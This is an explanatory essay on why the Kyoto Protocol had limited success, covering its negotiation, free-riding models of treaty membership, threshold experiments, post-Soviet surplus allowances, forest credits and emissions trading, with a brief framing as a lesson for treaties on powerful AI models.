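# Why the Kyoto Protocol had limited success, and what its failures teach about international agreements on global risks

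## What the Kyoto Protocol was

The Kyoto Protocol is an international climate treaty that governments adopted in Kyoto, Japan, on 11 December 1997. It was the first treaty to set binding numerical limits on greenhouse-gas emissions, and it set them only for industrialised and post-communist countries. Together, these countries agreed to cut their average annual emissions for 2008 to 2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. A second round of limits ran from 2013 to 2020. Almost every country with a limit met it on paper, while world emissions kept rising.

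People who study AI governance look at Kyoto because a treaty limiting the most powerful AI models would pose a similar problem. A country that held back would bear the burden itself, while everyone would share any gain in safety. Kyoto is also one of the few cases in which governments negotiated a numerical limit on a valuable economic activity and then applied it for years, so researchers can study what happened instead of guessing.

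### Climate protection as a public good

Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Brazil. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a summary by the secretariat of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which administers the treaty, likewise states that where emissions fall makes no difference to the climate. Cutting emissions by a tonne slightly reduces the damage to every country, including those that did nothing to help make the cut. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because no one can exclude others from it and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest.

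A country that closes a coal plant bears the entire cost but gets only its own share of the benefit of lower emissions, which for most countries is very small. Each government can therefore do better by free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' cuts without making its own. If every government does this, emissions keep rising, and all of them may end up worse off than if they had cut together.

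The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, finds that countries also missed emissions targets set before the first climate treaty. In 1988 participants at a semi-official conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from that year's level by 2005. By 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. In practice, no particular country was responsible for meeting the global target, but individual targets did no better. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the Toronto figure on their own, and none of them did. These missed pledges are consistent with free-riding but do not prove it was the cause, since governments also miss targets that would benefit only their own countries. They also help explain the appeal of a treaty, in which each country's effort could depend on the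 efforts of the rest.

### From the Framework Convention to Paris

The first climate treaty, the Framework Convention of 1992, aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous human interference with the climate. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice held that the Convention requires all parties to publish inventories of their emissions and industrialised parties to adopt policies to limit theirs. But the Convention sets no binding limit on how much any country may emit, and mentions only an aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels.

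The Convention also divided its members, listing the industrialised and post-communist countries in Annex I. These countries were to take the lead under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds that all countries share the duty to protect the climate, but that each country's share depends on its past emissions and what it can afford.

At their first conference, in Berlin, the parties conceded that their existing commitments were inadequate. On 7 April 1995 they adopted the Berlin Mandate, which opened negotiations on numerical emission limits with deadlines, to be completed in 1997. Developing countries refused to accept any limits. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* gives their reasons: the industrialised countries had caused the problem, poorer countries had to put development and ending poverty first, and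 they had less money to pay for cuts. The other governments gave way, and India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996) reports the agreement that developing countries would take on no new commitments. Their case was strong on grounds of fairness, but the exemption meant that the limits did not cover the countries whose emissions were about to grow fastest.

A working group then spent more than two years drafting a text. According to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the group sent its draft to Kyoto with many elements unresolved, and its final session there, on 30 November 1997, reached no substantive conclusions. The conference adopted the Protocol eleven days later. European officials had come to Kyoto offering to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the other rich countries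 of the OECD did the same. The others refused, and Europe settled for 8 per cent. The European Community had similarly proposed a carbon and energy tax in 1992 on condition that the rest of the OECD adopt one too, and dropped the plan when they would not.

Governments accepted their limits before much of the detail was settled. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) points out that the rules for counting emissions from forests and land use were not yet final. Negotiators agreed most of the working rules, on accounting, trading and review, at Marrakesh in 2001, and Kyoto's parties formally adopted them at their first meeting, in Montreal in December 2005.

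By then the Protocol had been in force for less than a year. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, the largest emitter in the group, refused to ratify, the treaty could not meet the emissions requirement without Russia. Russia ratified it, and the Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after the Kyoto conference.

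Each limit applied to a country's total emissions over a span of years, called a commitment period, so a cold winter or a boom in one year did not by itself put the country in breach. The first commitment period ran from 2008 to 2012. Governments failed to agree on a successor treaty at Copenhagen in 2009. At Durban in 2011 and Doha in 2012, they agreed on a second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020, in which a changed list of countries would jointly cut emissions to at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels. The amendment containing the new limits needed acceptance by 144 parties and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

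In December 2015, governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which every country draws up its own pledge. They have set no Kyoto limits for the years after 2020. The International Court of Justice considers the Protocol still in force, and says a state that missed its limit in either commitment period may have committed an internationally wrongful act. But UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025) gave 31 March 2026 as the closing date for the transaction log, the central system that checked every transfer of emission units between countries.

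### The bargain and the first step

Annex B of the Protocol lists emission limits for 37 countries and the European Community. An Annex B country is an industrialised or post-communist country with a numerical emission limit under Kyoto. (The list overlaps heavily with the Convention's Annex I, and many writers use the two names interchangeably.) The limits averaged 5 per cent below 1990 levels but varied widely. The European Community accepted a limit 8 per cent below 1990, the United States 7 per cent and Japan 6 per cent. Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could go 8 per cent above.

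The limits covered six gases, which UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amounts* (2017) lists as carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, hydrofluorocarbons, perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride. The accounts converted each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, so a government could meet its limit by capturing methane from landfills or by burning less coal, whichever was cheaper.

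An Annex B country could also meet its limit by paying for cuts elsewhere. Each Annex B country received tradable allowances, each permitting one tonne of emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent, and a country that emitted less than its limit could sell its spare allowances to one that emitted more. Governments could also buy credits from projects that were supposed to reduce emissions in other countries, including developing countries without limits. A group of countries could pool their limits and redistribute them among themselves, as the members of the European Community did. These options follow from the public-good character of the problem. Saving a tonne of emissions has the same effect on the atmosphere wherever it happens, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest cuts.

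A cut of 5 per cent by some of the world's countries could do very little for the climate on its own. Barrett explains that the world must eventually cut its net emissions to zero to hold the concentration of carbon dioxide steady at any level, because the oceans stop absorbing the excess once they reach equilibrium with the air. Kyoto therefore made sense only as the first in a series of agreements. Each later one would lower the limits on industrialised countries, and more developing countries would accept limits until every country had one.

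The Protocol was meant to cut emissions largely through prices. Trade in allowances would create a single international price per tonne of emissions. As governments tightened the limits, the price would rise, first encouraging energy saving and a switch to cleaner fuels. Firms that expected it to keep rising would spend money on research in advance. Eventually, renewable or nuclear power would replace fossil fuels, or companies would capture the carbon dioxide and store it. Barrett calls this "an elegant and audacious construct" but argues that it could not work.

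Each commitment period was meant to be stricter and broader than the last. The second was tighter on paper than the first, but the countries with limits in it accounted for a smaller share of world emissions, and no third period followed.

### Participation, compliance and depth

Barrett argues that an effective climate treaty must attract broad participation, give its members reasons to comply, and require substantial cuts in emissions. He says meeting one or two of these conditions is easy but not enough, and he judges that Kyoto met none.

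*Participation* means which countries join an agreement, accept obligations under it and stay in it. The number of members is a poor measure of this. Kyoto has 192 parties, but fewer than forty ever had an emissions limit, and according to Barrett, China, India and the other developing countries joined only because membership did not require them to cut emissions.

*Compliance* means doing what the agreement requires. A country without a limit complies without effort. A country that exceeds its limit also complies if it buys enough allowances to cover the difference, which the rules allow.

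*Depth*, a common term among scholars of treaties, means how far an agreement makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. It corresponds to Barrett's demand for substantial cuts. A limit can look strict and have no depth. Russia's limit was its 1990 level of emissions, and by 2005, after the collapse of Soviet industry, its emissions were already almost 29 per cent below that. Depth is also the hardest of the three to establish. Anyone can look up who ratified a treaty and check official accounts for who complied, but depth has to be estimated, because no one can observe what countries would have done without the treaty.

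The 1992 Framework Convention shows how little broad participation and full compliance achieve when a treaty requires little. When Barrett wrote, only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had not joined, and he described compliance as perfect, but the convention did not require any country to reduce its emissions.

A treaty needs all three at once because its effect on world emissions is roughly the share of emissions it covers, multiplied by the extent to which members comply, multiplied by the size of the cut it induces. Suppose the members produce a quarter of the world's emissions, all of them comply, and the treaty makes them emit 5 per cent less than they otherwise would. World emissions then fall by 1.25 per cent, or by less if some factories move to countries outside the treaty. The quarter is realistic, since Morel and Shishlov calculate that the 36 countries that participated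 fully in the first commitment period produced 24 per cent of global emissions in 2010. The 5 per cent is only an assumption, because Kyoto set its limits relative to 1990 levels rather than to what countries would have emitted without the treaty.

Barrett also argues that these conditions conflict, so negotiators tend to secure one by weakening another. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan made their own ratification conditional on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. Granting this credit increased participation but reduced the treaty's overall effect. Similarly, unrestricted trading let a country comply by buying surplus allowances from Russia or Ukraine, even though global emissions might not fall at all.

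In 2008, as the first period opened, Barrett expected open breaches. Canada's emissions in 2005 had been about 30 per cent above its limit. The record turned out better than he feared, at least formally. Canada withdrew, and the UNFCCC reports that all the Annex I countries with Kyoto limits are in compliance. This does little to rebut his wider case, because he had already noted how easily countries could comply by buying credits, and we would also expect perfect compliance if the limits required very little.

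A defender of Kyoto could argue that a first step need not meet all of Barrett's conditions, and that it can be shallow if deeper agreements can build on it. Morel and Shishlov credit the Protocol with starting monitoring and reporting systems that produced reliable information on emissions. The disagreement is then about whether a shallow start makes deeper agreements easier to reach later or only delays the point at which membership becomes expensive. Barrett's reasoning favours the second view, because every tightening of the limits would have made staying in more expensive, and Kyoto had no provision to deter countries from leaving.

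## Why countries free-ride on climate agreements

A government can leave a treaty by giving notice, and one that never joined has no obligations under it. No higher authority can force either to take part. A climate treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the early 1990s, several economists worked out how many countries such a treaty could include. The best-known results come from *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) and *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991). Both found that only a few countries would cooperate, at least when cooperation would bring large gains.

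### The three-country treaty

Suppose that N identical countries share the atmosphere. Each chooses how many units of emissions to cut, a quantity economists call abatement. Write q for one country's abatement and Q for the total. Each country's payoff is

b × Q − c × q²/2

The first term is the benefit each country receives, which is b for every unit that any country cuts. The second term is the cost of the country's own cuts, which rises faster than the cuts themselves because a country makes the cheapest ones first.

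A country acting alone cuts emissions until the cost of cutting one more unit, c × q, equals its own benefit from that unit, b, so it cuts q = b/c. The members of a treaty choose their cuts to maximise their combined payoff. If there are k members, one more unit brings the group a benefit of k × b, so each member cuts kb/c. Countries outside the treaty still cut b/c.

With 100 countries and b and c both equal to 1, each country cuts one unit if there is no treaty, so total abatement is 100 and each gets 100 − 0.5 = 99.5. If all 100 cooperate, each cuts 100 units and gets 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000, about fifty times as much. But if one country leaves the treaty, it goes back to cutting one unit while the other 99 cut 99 units each, and its payoff rises to 9,801.5.

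Leaving a treaty is attractive unless the treaty is very small. A member that leaves a treaty of k countries reduces its own abatement from k to 1, which lowers its abatement costs by (k² − 1)/2. It loses the benefit of the k − 1 units it no longer cuts. It loses another k − 1 because each of the remaining k − 1 members also cuts one unit less, now that they are maximizing the joint payoff of one fewer country. A member therefore gains by leaving if (k² − 1)/2 is greater than 2(k − 1), which simplifies to k > 3. The same comparison shows that an outsider loses nothing by joining a treaty of two.

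| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 101.5 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 101.5 | 105.5 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 104 | 111.5 | 105.5 |
| 10 | 140 | 189.5 | 171.5 |
| 100 | 5,000 | – | 9,801.5 |

In a treaty with three members, each country is indifferent between staying and leaving. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, therefore counts treaties with two or three members as stable, along with having no treaty. Barrett, explaining the model for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, assumes that an indifferent country joins, which makes three the stable size.

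Changing b and c does not change the number of members. The gain and the loss from leaving are both multiples of b²/c, so worse climate damage (a higher b) or cheaper clean energy (a lower c) would increase both by the same proportion, and a fourth country still would not join.

The three-country treaty also achieves very little, raising the combined payoff of the 100 countries by 588, compared with 490,050 under full cooperation. In the FAO paper's example with ten countries, a treaty of three achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain, so treaties in this model do better when only a few countries share a problem.

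### Why large treaties tend to gain little

Many treaties, including Kyoto, have far more than the three members the theory predicts, which economists have called the paradox of international agreements. The mismatch arises partly because the prediction of three depends on the formula used for costs and benefits. The FAO paper lists other formulas under which a stable treaty has no members, two members, or any number up to all the countries involved. Only one of these formulas allows large treaties, and when many countries are involved, it does so only if full cooperation would gain them very little over no cooperation.

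*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) illustrates this logic with a simpler model, in which each country either cooperates or does not. Suppose there are 150 countries, cooperating costs a country 149, and each cooperating country gives every country a benefit of 1. If all cooperate, each nets 1. If one leaves, the other 149 each net 0 by continuing, so they may as well stop. A country considering leaving knows that its exit would end the treaty, so it stays.

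If the cost is instead 4 and the benefit 3, full cooperation gives each of the 150 countries 446. A country that left would get 447, and the others would keep cooperating because they would still get 443 each. Countries therefore keep leaving until only two are cooperating. Members' threat to abandon the treaty if one of them leaves is plausible only when the treaty is barely worth having.

A treaty can also attract more members by requiring less. The standard model assumes that members always choose the cuts that are best for the group, however deep. Suppose instead that all 100 countries in the earlier example agreed to cut just three units each. Each would get 295.5, and a country that left while the others kept to their cuts would get 297.5. The gain from leaving would fall from 4,801.5 to 2, so a mild deterrent would be enough to keep countries in. Every country would do much better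 than under the three-country treaty, though the group would get only 4 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. Harstad also finds that shallow agreements can attract more members. This is an argument for modest first targets, but countries join because the cuts are shallow, and the temptation to leave returns as the targets tighten.

### Repeated play and minimum membership

Governments meet year after year, but the standard model lets them choose only once. Folk theorems, the standard results on repeated games, show that any number of patient players can sustain full cooperation if each expects the others to punish a breach. In the example, the 100 countries could agree that if anyone cheats, every country will go back to cutting one unit forever. A country that cheated would get 9,801.5 for one round and 99.5 in every round after that, instead of a steady 5,000.

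Barrett replies that the other countries would not carry out the threat. After a breach, the 99 countries still complying could punish the one that cheated and get 99.5 each, or keep cooperating without it and get 4,901.5 each. Because their diplomats can talk, they would renegotiate. He therefore requires that the punishing countries, as a group, not want to call off the punishment. In the yes-or-no model, this requirement brings back the earlier limits despite repetition, so 150 countries can sustain full cooperation in the first case but only two can in the second.

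A more optimistic school argues that all the countries concerned can form a lasting agreement. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, calls this the "grand stable coalition" thesis and contrasts it with the "small stable coalitions" thesis. Barrett objects that some of the work behind the optimistic view relies on punishments that countries would not impose. The two sides disagree about what happens to a treaty after an important country refuses to take part. Kyoto is only one case, but it fits Barrett's assumption better, since the other countries went ahead after the United States refused.

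A minimum-membership clause is meant to make the threat of collapse automatic. If a treaty takes effect only when all 100 countries ratify, a country that refuses gets 99.5 instead of 5,000. But the other 99 would then have good reason to sign a new treaty without the clause. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help countries to coordinate. A country may be willing to ratify only if it knows that enough others will. Kyoto's clause gave countries this assurance, but it applied only to the treaty's entry into force, so it could not keep Canada in later.

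### Compliance and withdrawal

In the 1990s, scholars of international law argued over why countries mostly comply with treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that the norm of keeping agreements was enough and that sanctions were rarely necessary. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered that countries comply because they avoid agreements that require much of them. Barrett tested the first view by assuming that every member always complies. In his model, the stable treaty still had few members whenever the gains from cooperation were large, because no norm obliges a country to join.

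He concludes that deterring free-riders is harder than enforcing compliance, and that a treaty which deters them needs no further measures to make members comply. The worst a cheating member can do is emit as much as it would outside the treaty, so a punishment big enough to stop countries from leaving is also big enough to stop them from cheating. But a penalty for missing a target does not deter a country that can withdraw before the penalty applies.

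In *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* (2013), Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre argue that an effective climate agreement must give countries reasons to join with deep commitments, to stay, and to comply. They count five kinds of free-riding under Kyoto: refusing to ratify, withdrawing, joining with lenient limits, joining with no limits, and possibly failing to comply. A compliance system would have covered only the last of these. Barrett had already warned in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) that the treaty did not deter non-compliance and only weakly deterred countries from staying out. Governments later added penalties for missed targets, but these did not strengthen the deterrent against staying out.

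Harstad gives a reason to doubt that compliance is so easy to secure. Other countries can see when a country refuses to join and can adjust at once, but a member that cheats benefits from their restraint until they notice. Barrett's model of treaty membership assumes that everyone can see what each country does. His view that participation is the harder problem is therefore most likely to hold where verification is quick and reliable. A treaty on something easy to hide might face both problems in full.

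### How leakage makes free-riding worse

The standard model also assumes that outsiders do not react to what members do. In practice, outsiders' emissions may rise because members cut theirs, an effect known as leakage. A steel company that has to pay for its emissions may lose orders to a competitor in a country without limits. Members that burn less oil and coal also lower the world price of these fuels, so outsiders burn more.

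Leakage reduces the benefit members get from cutting emissions. Suppose that the three members in the example each cut three units, six more in total than they would have cut alone, and that higher emissions elsewhere offset a quarter of this extra reduction. A member's payoff falls from 101.5 to 100, barely above the 99.5 it would get with no treaty. It would get about 101 if it left, so the third member now leaves. The members could keep the treaty together by cutting less, but the treaty would then lower world emissions by only about 2.8 units, compared with six if there were no leakage.

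Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, likewise describe free-riding incentives as stronger when there is leakage. Kyoto risked leakage because it limited emissions in some countries but not others. Barrett pointed out in 1998 that leakage grows with differences in the cost of cutting emissions, so a treaty that leaves many countries out can be both expensive for its members and ineffective. The theory shows only that leakage could happen, so how much Kyoto caused has to be measured.

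Leakage helps in one way, by making threats to restrict trade with outsiders more credible. Countries usually hurt themselves when they impose such restrictions, which makes the threat hard to believe. But if a restriction also stops their own industry from moving abroad, they have a reason to carry it out. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this is mainly why the trade measures in the ozone treaty were credible.

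### Unequal countries and side payments

Real countries differ. A large country, or one that expects severe damage, gains more from its own cuts and will make more of them without a treaty. According to the FAO paper, these differences also help explain how a treaty might form, since the countries with the most to gain can go first. When the model treats all countries as identical, each would rather stay outside the treaty, and the model does not determine which three will join.

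When countries differ, those keen on a treaty can pay reluctant ones to join. Even identical countries could use such payments. In the example, a fourth country would lose 1.5 by joining the three-country treaty, since it gets 105.5 outside and 104 inside. The three members could cover that loss by paying it 0.5 each and still finish with 103.5, two more than before. But once it joins, each of the original three could get 105.5 by leaving, so the payment works only if they have bound themselves to stay. In Carraro and Siniscalco's 1993 model, payments combined with some form of commitment can bring in more countries, and sometimes all of them. Barrett doubts that states can make such commitments, and argues that without credible enforcement, payments change almost nothing.

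Inequality also makes agreement harder. Hovi and colleagues note that countries differ in past emissions, vulnerability and ability to pay, and that governments tend to favour whichever principle of fairness suits them. A country that wants to free-ride can then present its refusal as a protest against unfair terms. Sometimes the protest is justified, as when India and others refused limits in 1995, so free-riding is hard to distinguish from a legitimate complaint.

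### Technology and the length of treaties

Harstad extends the standard model by letting countries invest in green technology as well as choose their emissions, and by letting them decide how long each agreement will last. A treaty in his models limits emissions but leaves investment to each government.

A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit at the next negotiation. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Countries that foresee it invest less beforehand, and if negotiations are frequent, the lost investment can leave everyone worse off than with no treaty. A longer commitment period gives countries time to benefit from what they build, but nobody knows today what the right limits will be in several decades. The best length is therefore longer when equipment lasts and shorter when the climate is hard to predict.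 Harstad also describes how countries could avoid this trade-off by leaving strict limits in force as the default while they negotiate new ones. Kyoto had short periods and no such default, and governments settled its second round of limits only in the last month of the first period.

The hold-up problem can also help with participation. Suppose a country that was expected to join stays out. The others may then sign only a short agreement, hoping that it will come back, and everyone invests little in the meantime. The free-rider suffers from this too, because low investment means higher emissions. In the version with this threat, a country prefers to take part as long as the number of members is no more than

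3 + 2δ/(χ − δ)

Here δ is the weight countries give to the next period compared with this one, and χ is how steeply the cost of green investment rises relative to the cost of using less energy. With δ at 0.9, the limit is 4 countries if χ is 2, and 21 if χ is 1. When investment is very expensive, the limit falls back towards three. A second condition is that the remaining members must prefer the short agreement. If the group is so large that one absent country hardly matters, they will sign a long agreement without it, so the threat of a short one is not credible.

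So treaties are not always limited to three members, but Harstad's result depends on members expecting the free-rider to return, and on the order in which countries invest and negotiate. He cites later work by Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach, who changed the timing so that short agreements caused no hold-up and again found that treaties stayed small. Kyoto provides little evidence for the threat, since members kept the five-year period they had agreed before the American refusal, and the United States did not join the next one. Harstad warns that two observations, Kyoto and Paris, are too few to decide between theories.

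### Known and unknown thresholds

In all these models, each extra tonne of emissions does a little more harm. A known threshold for catastrophe would change the incentives. A country that expects the others to do only their share of what is needed to stay below the threshold has a strong reason to do its own, because its failure alone would cause a catastrophe that it would also suffer. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes nature as the enforcer of such an agreement.

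*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people behave this way with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each to contribute to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. In other versions, a wheel spun after everyone had contributed set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

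When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be. All 20 groups that did not know the threshold failed. Sixteen contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 per cent. These 20 groups had proposed larger targets than the groups that knew the threshold, about 166 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80.

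The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a student whose nine partners give 15 chips each can spend €6 on the last 15 chips and avoid losing €15. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the risk of that loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05 return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so each student would like the others to buy it.

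The theory therefore predicts that, with these prices, cooperation will hold if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips and fail if it is wider. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports results for 500 students and five ranges.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
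|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 exactly, so the new evidence probably comes from the three ranges in between. That evidence fits the prediction well, although even a little uncertainty seems to have done some harm.

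Students playing once for a few euros differ greatly from governments. They were identical within the game, had no voters or coal industries to consider, and could not leave. The theory predicts no contributions when the threshold is very uncertain, but many students bought their cheap chips anyway. People also cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Warnings about tipping points may therefore increase cooperation even if they cannot sustain an agreement.

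The threshold for climate catastrophe is highly uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the critical threshold for the polar ice sheets lies somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and they consider much of the uncertainty irreducible. They conclude that fear of catastrophe alone will not stop governments from free-riding, and that a treaty needs its own deterrent, such as restrictions on trade with countries that stay out.

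## Emission targets, surplus allowances and offset credits

Besides cutting its own emissions, a country could meet its Kyoto limit by claiming credit for the carbon its forests absorbed or by buying units from abroad, and some of these units represented no cut in emissions. Economists' models of climate treaties usually assume instead that a country cuts its emissions by as much as it promises.

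### From a percentage to a budget

Annex B gives each country a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), turns this percentage into a budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012:

budget = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and has a target of 8 per cent below that level. For the five-year commitment period, it receives 100 × 0.92 × 5 = 460 allowances. If it keeps emitting 100 units a year, it will need 500 and be 40 short. A second country also emitted 100 units in 1990, but its target is to stay at that level, so it receives 500 allowances. If its industry has since collapsed and it emits 70 units a year, it uses 350 and can sell 150. If it sells 40 of them to the first country,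 both meet their targets, although neither has acted to cut emissions.

At the end of the period, a country needed enough units to cover its total emissions. It could count units it had bought but not those it had sold. It could also ask to carry unused allowances over into the next period.

A country's base year could matter as much as its percentage target. Post-communist countries could ask to use a year other than 1990, and Zhang (1999), in *Estimating the size of the potential market for the Kyoto flexibility mechanisms*, lists four that did. Bulgaria and Romania used 1989, Poland used 1988, and Hungary used its average for 1985 to 1987. Their emissions were higher in those years than in 1990, so they received more allowances. Before Kyoto, negotiators had discussed moving every country's base year to 1995, but they accepted 1995 only as an option for three industrial gases. Moving every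 country to 1995 would have removed much of the surplus in the former Soviet bloc, where emissions had already fallen by 20 to 46 per cent.

The European Community's 15 members each had a target of −8 per cent in Annex B, but they redistributed their allowances among themselves. Under the new shares, which Barrett lists, Luxembourg had to cut emissions by 28 per cent, while Portugal could increase them by 27 per cent. As long as the group stayed within its combined allowance, every member counted as complying, even one that exceeded its own share.

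### The post-Soviet surplus

When the Soviet bloc's planned economies collapsed, factories closed and energy use fell. Morel and Shishlov calculate that by 1997 the post-communist countries with Kyoto limits were emitting 2.22 billion tonnes a year less than in their base years. Their limits were still based on base-year emissions, so the treaty gave them allowances for emissions they no longer produced. Critics called these surplus allowances "hot air".

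The 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto throughout the first period had a joint target of 4 per cent below base-year emissions. Morel and Shishlov estimate that without the allowances for the pre-1997 fall, the target would have been 22.5 per cent below. Most of that reduction had already happened before 1997, so the countries would not have had to cut emissions by another 22.5 per cent.

Negotiators knew about the surplus and expected the United States to buy much of it. Zhang's estimates show why this seemed tolerable. Working mostly from government projections, he calculated that the countries on course to exceed their limits would do so by about 2.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2010, with the United States responsible for about two-thirds of the excess. He expected a surplus of only about 0.4 billion tonnes in other countries. Even if buyers had used every surplus allowance,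 they would still have had to cover most of their excess in other ways.

Zhang's surplus is much smaller than Morel and Shishlov's because he forecast how far emissions would be below the limits in 2010, after some economic recovery, while they measured how far emissions had fallen by 1997. The recovery was weaker than he expected. He projected that Russia would be 4 per cent below its limit in 2010 and Ukraine 15 per cent, but in 2005 they were 29 and 55 per cent below. Other forecasts he collected put the former Soviet Union's limit anywhere from 1 to 49 per cent above its expected emissions, so nobody in the late 1990s could have been confident about the size of the surplus.

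The American refusal to ratify then removed the largest expected buyer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported in *Policy analysis of the effects of the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) that the surplus in Russia and Ukraine was then roughly as large as the shortfall in Europe, Japan, Canada and the other countries above their limits. As a group, the remaining countries could probably comply with almost no effort. Some of the models the IPCC reviewed still predicted a positive price for emissions, but only because Russia and Ukraine could hold allowances back to raise the price or use them later.

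Negotiators also had reason to set generous limits for the post-communist countries, which Barrett says took part because they received a surplus. In 1997 Russia could not know how fast its economy would recover, and a limit set at its depressed level of emissions might have become expensive. Leaving room for recovery was therefore reasonable, but the treaty had no way to withdraw the extra allowances if the recovery did not come.

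### Credit for forests

A growing forest takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and clearing a forest puts it back. The Protocol required countries to count the effects of planting and clearing forests since 1990. It did not settle how to count carbon absorbed by forests that already existed, which is a much harder question because those trees would have grown even without a treaty.

In 2001, governments meeting in Bonn and Marrakesh increased the amount of forest carbon that countries could count towards their limits. The United States had already pulled out, and Canada and Japan were demanding generous terms. Each country had a cap on its credit for managing existing forests, and the caps were supposed to exclude growth caused by the natural ageing of trees or by climate change. Morel and Shishlov find no clear relation between the caps and these effects.

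Another rule, already in the 1997 text, let countries that had been clearing forests in 1990 add the resulting emissions to their base year. Suppose a country emitted 100 units from fuel and industry and 30 from clearing land in 1990, and had a target of 108 per cent. Its budget would be 140.4 units a year. If it then stopped clearing land, it could increase its other emissions by 40 per cent and still comply. Australia gained most from this rule, which increased its allowance by 31.6 per cent of its base-year emissions. Australia may have reduced land clearing partly for climate reasons, but Barrett noted when Australia ratified that it would have to do very little more to meet its limit.

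The forest rules let Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia comply without buying units from abroad, according to Morel and Shishlov. Across all 36 countries, the rules added only about three percentage points to the measured reduction in emissions. Negotiators made a smaller exception for Iceland, letting it leave emissions from certain large industrial projects out of its total. Iceland excluded 14 per cent of its emissions this way, and would otherwise have had to buy units.

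### How allowance trading worked

Each government kept its allowances in an electronic registry. When Ukraine sold allowances to Japan, the central transaction log checked the transfer, then Ukraine's registry subtracted the allowances and Japan's added them, leaving the total unchanged. The check did not cover whether the seller had spare allowances because it had cut emissions or because its economy had collapsed.

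The Protocol requires trading to be "supplemental to domestic actions", but it sets no numerical limit on purchases. The European Union proposed one, although in Zhang's model fewer restrictions led to larger savings. Negotiators later dropped strict limits.

Some buyers of surplus allowances tried to ensure that their money reduced emissions. By the end of 2013 Japan had bought 226 million allowances, many through Green Investment Schemes. Under these schemes, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Ukraine promised to spend Japan's money on cutting their own emissions. Such deals could reduce emissions, but only if the money paid for cuts the sellers would not have made anyway.

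Morel and Shishlov find that most of the trade in allowances came from private sales within the European Union's own emissions trading system. Power stations and factories in that system needed a permit for each tonne they emitted, and when a company in one member state sold a permit to a company in another, a Kyoto allowance moved with it. The original 15 EU members could together have met their Kyoto limit without any trading.

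### Joint Implementation

Article 6 of the Protocol created Joint Implementation, which applied to projects in Annex B countries. A company might repair a leaking gas pipeline in Ukraine, earn offset credits for the leaks it prevented, and sell them to a company in Germany. The number of credits was the difference between the project's emissions and a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

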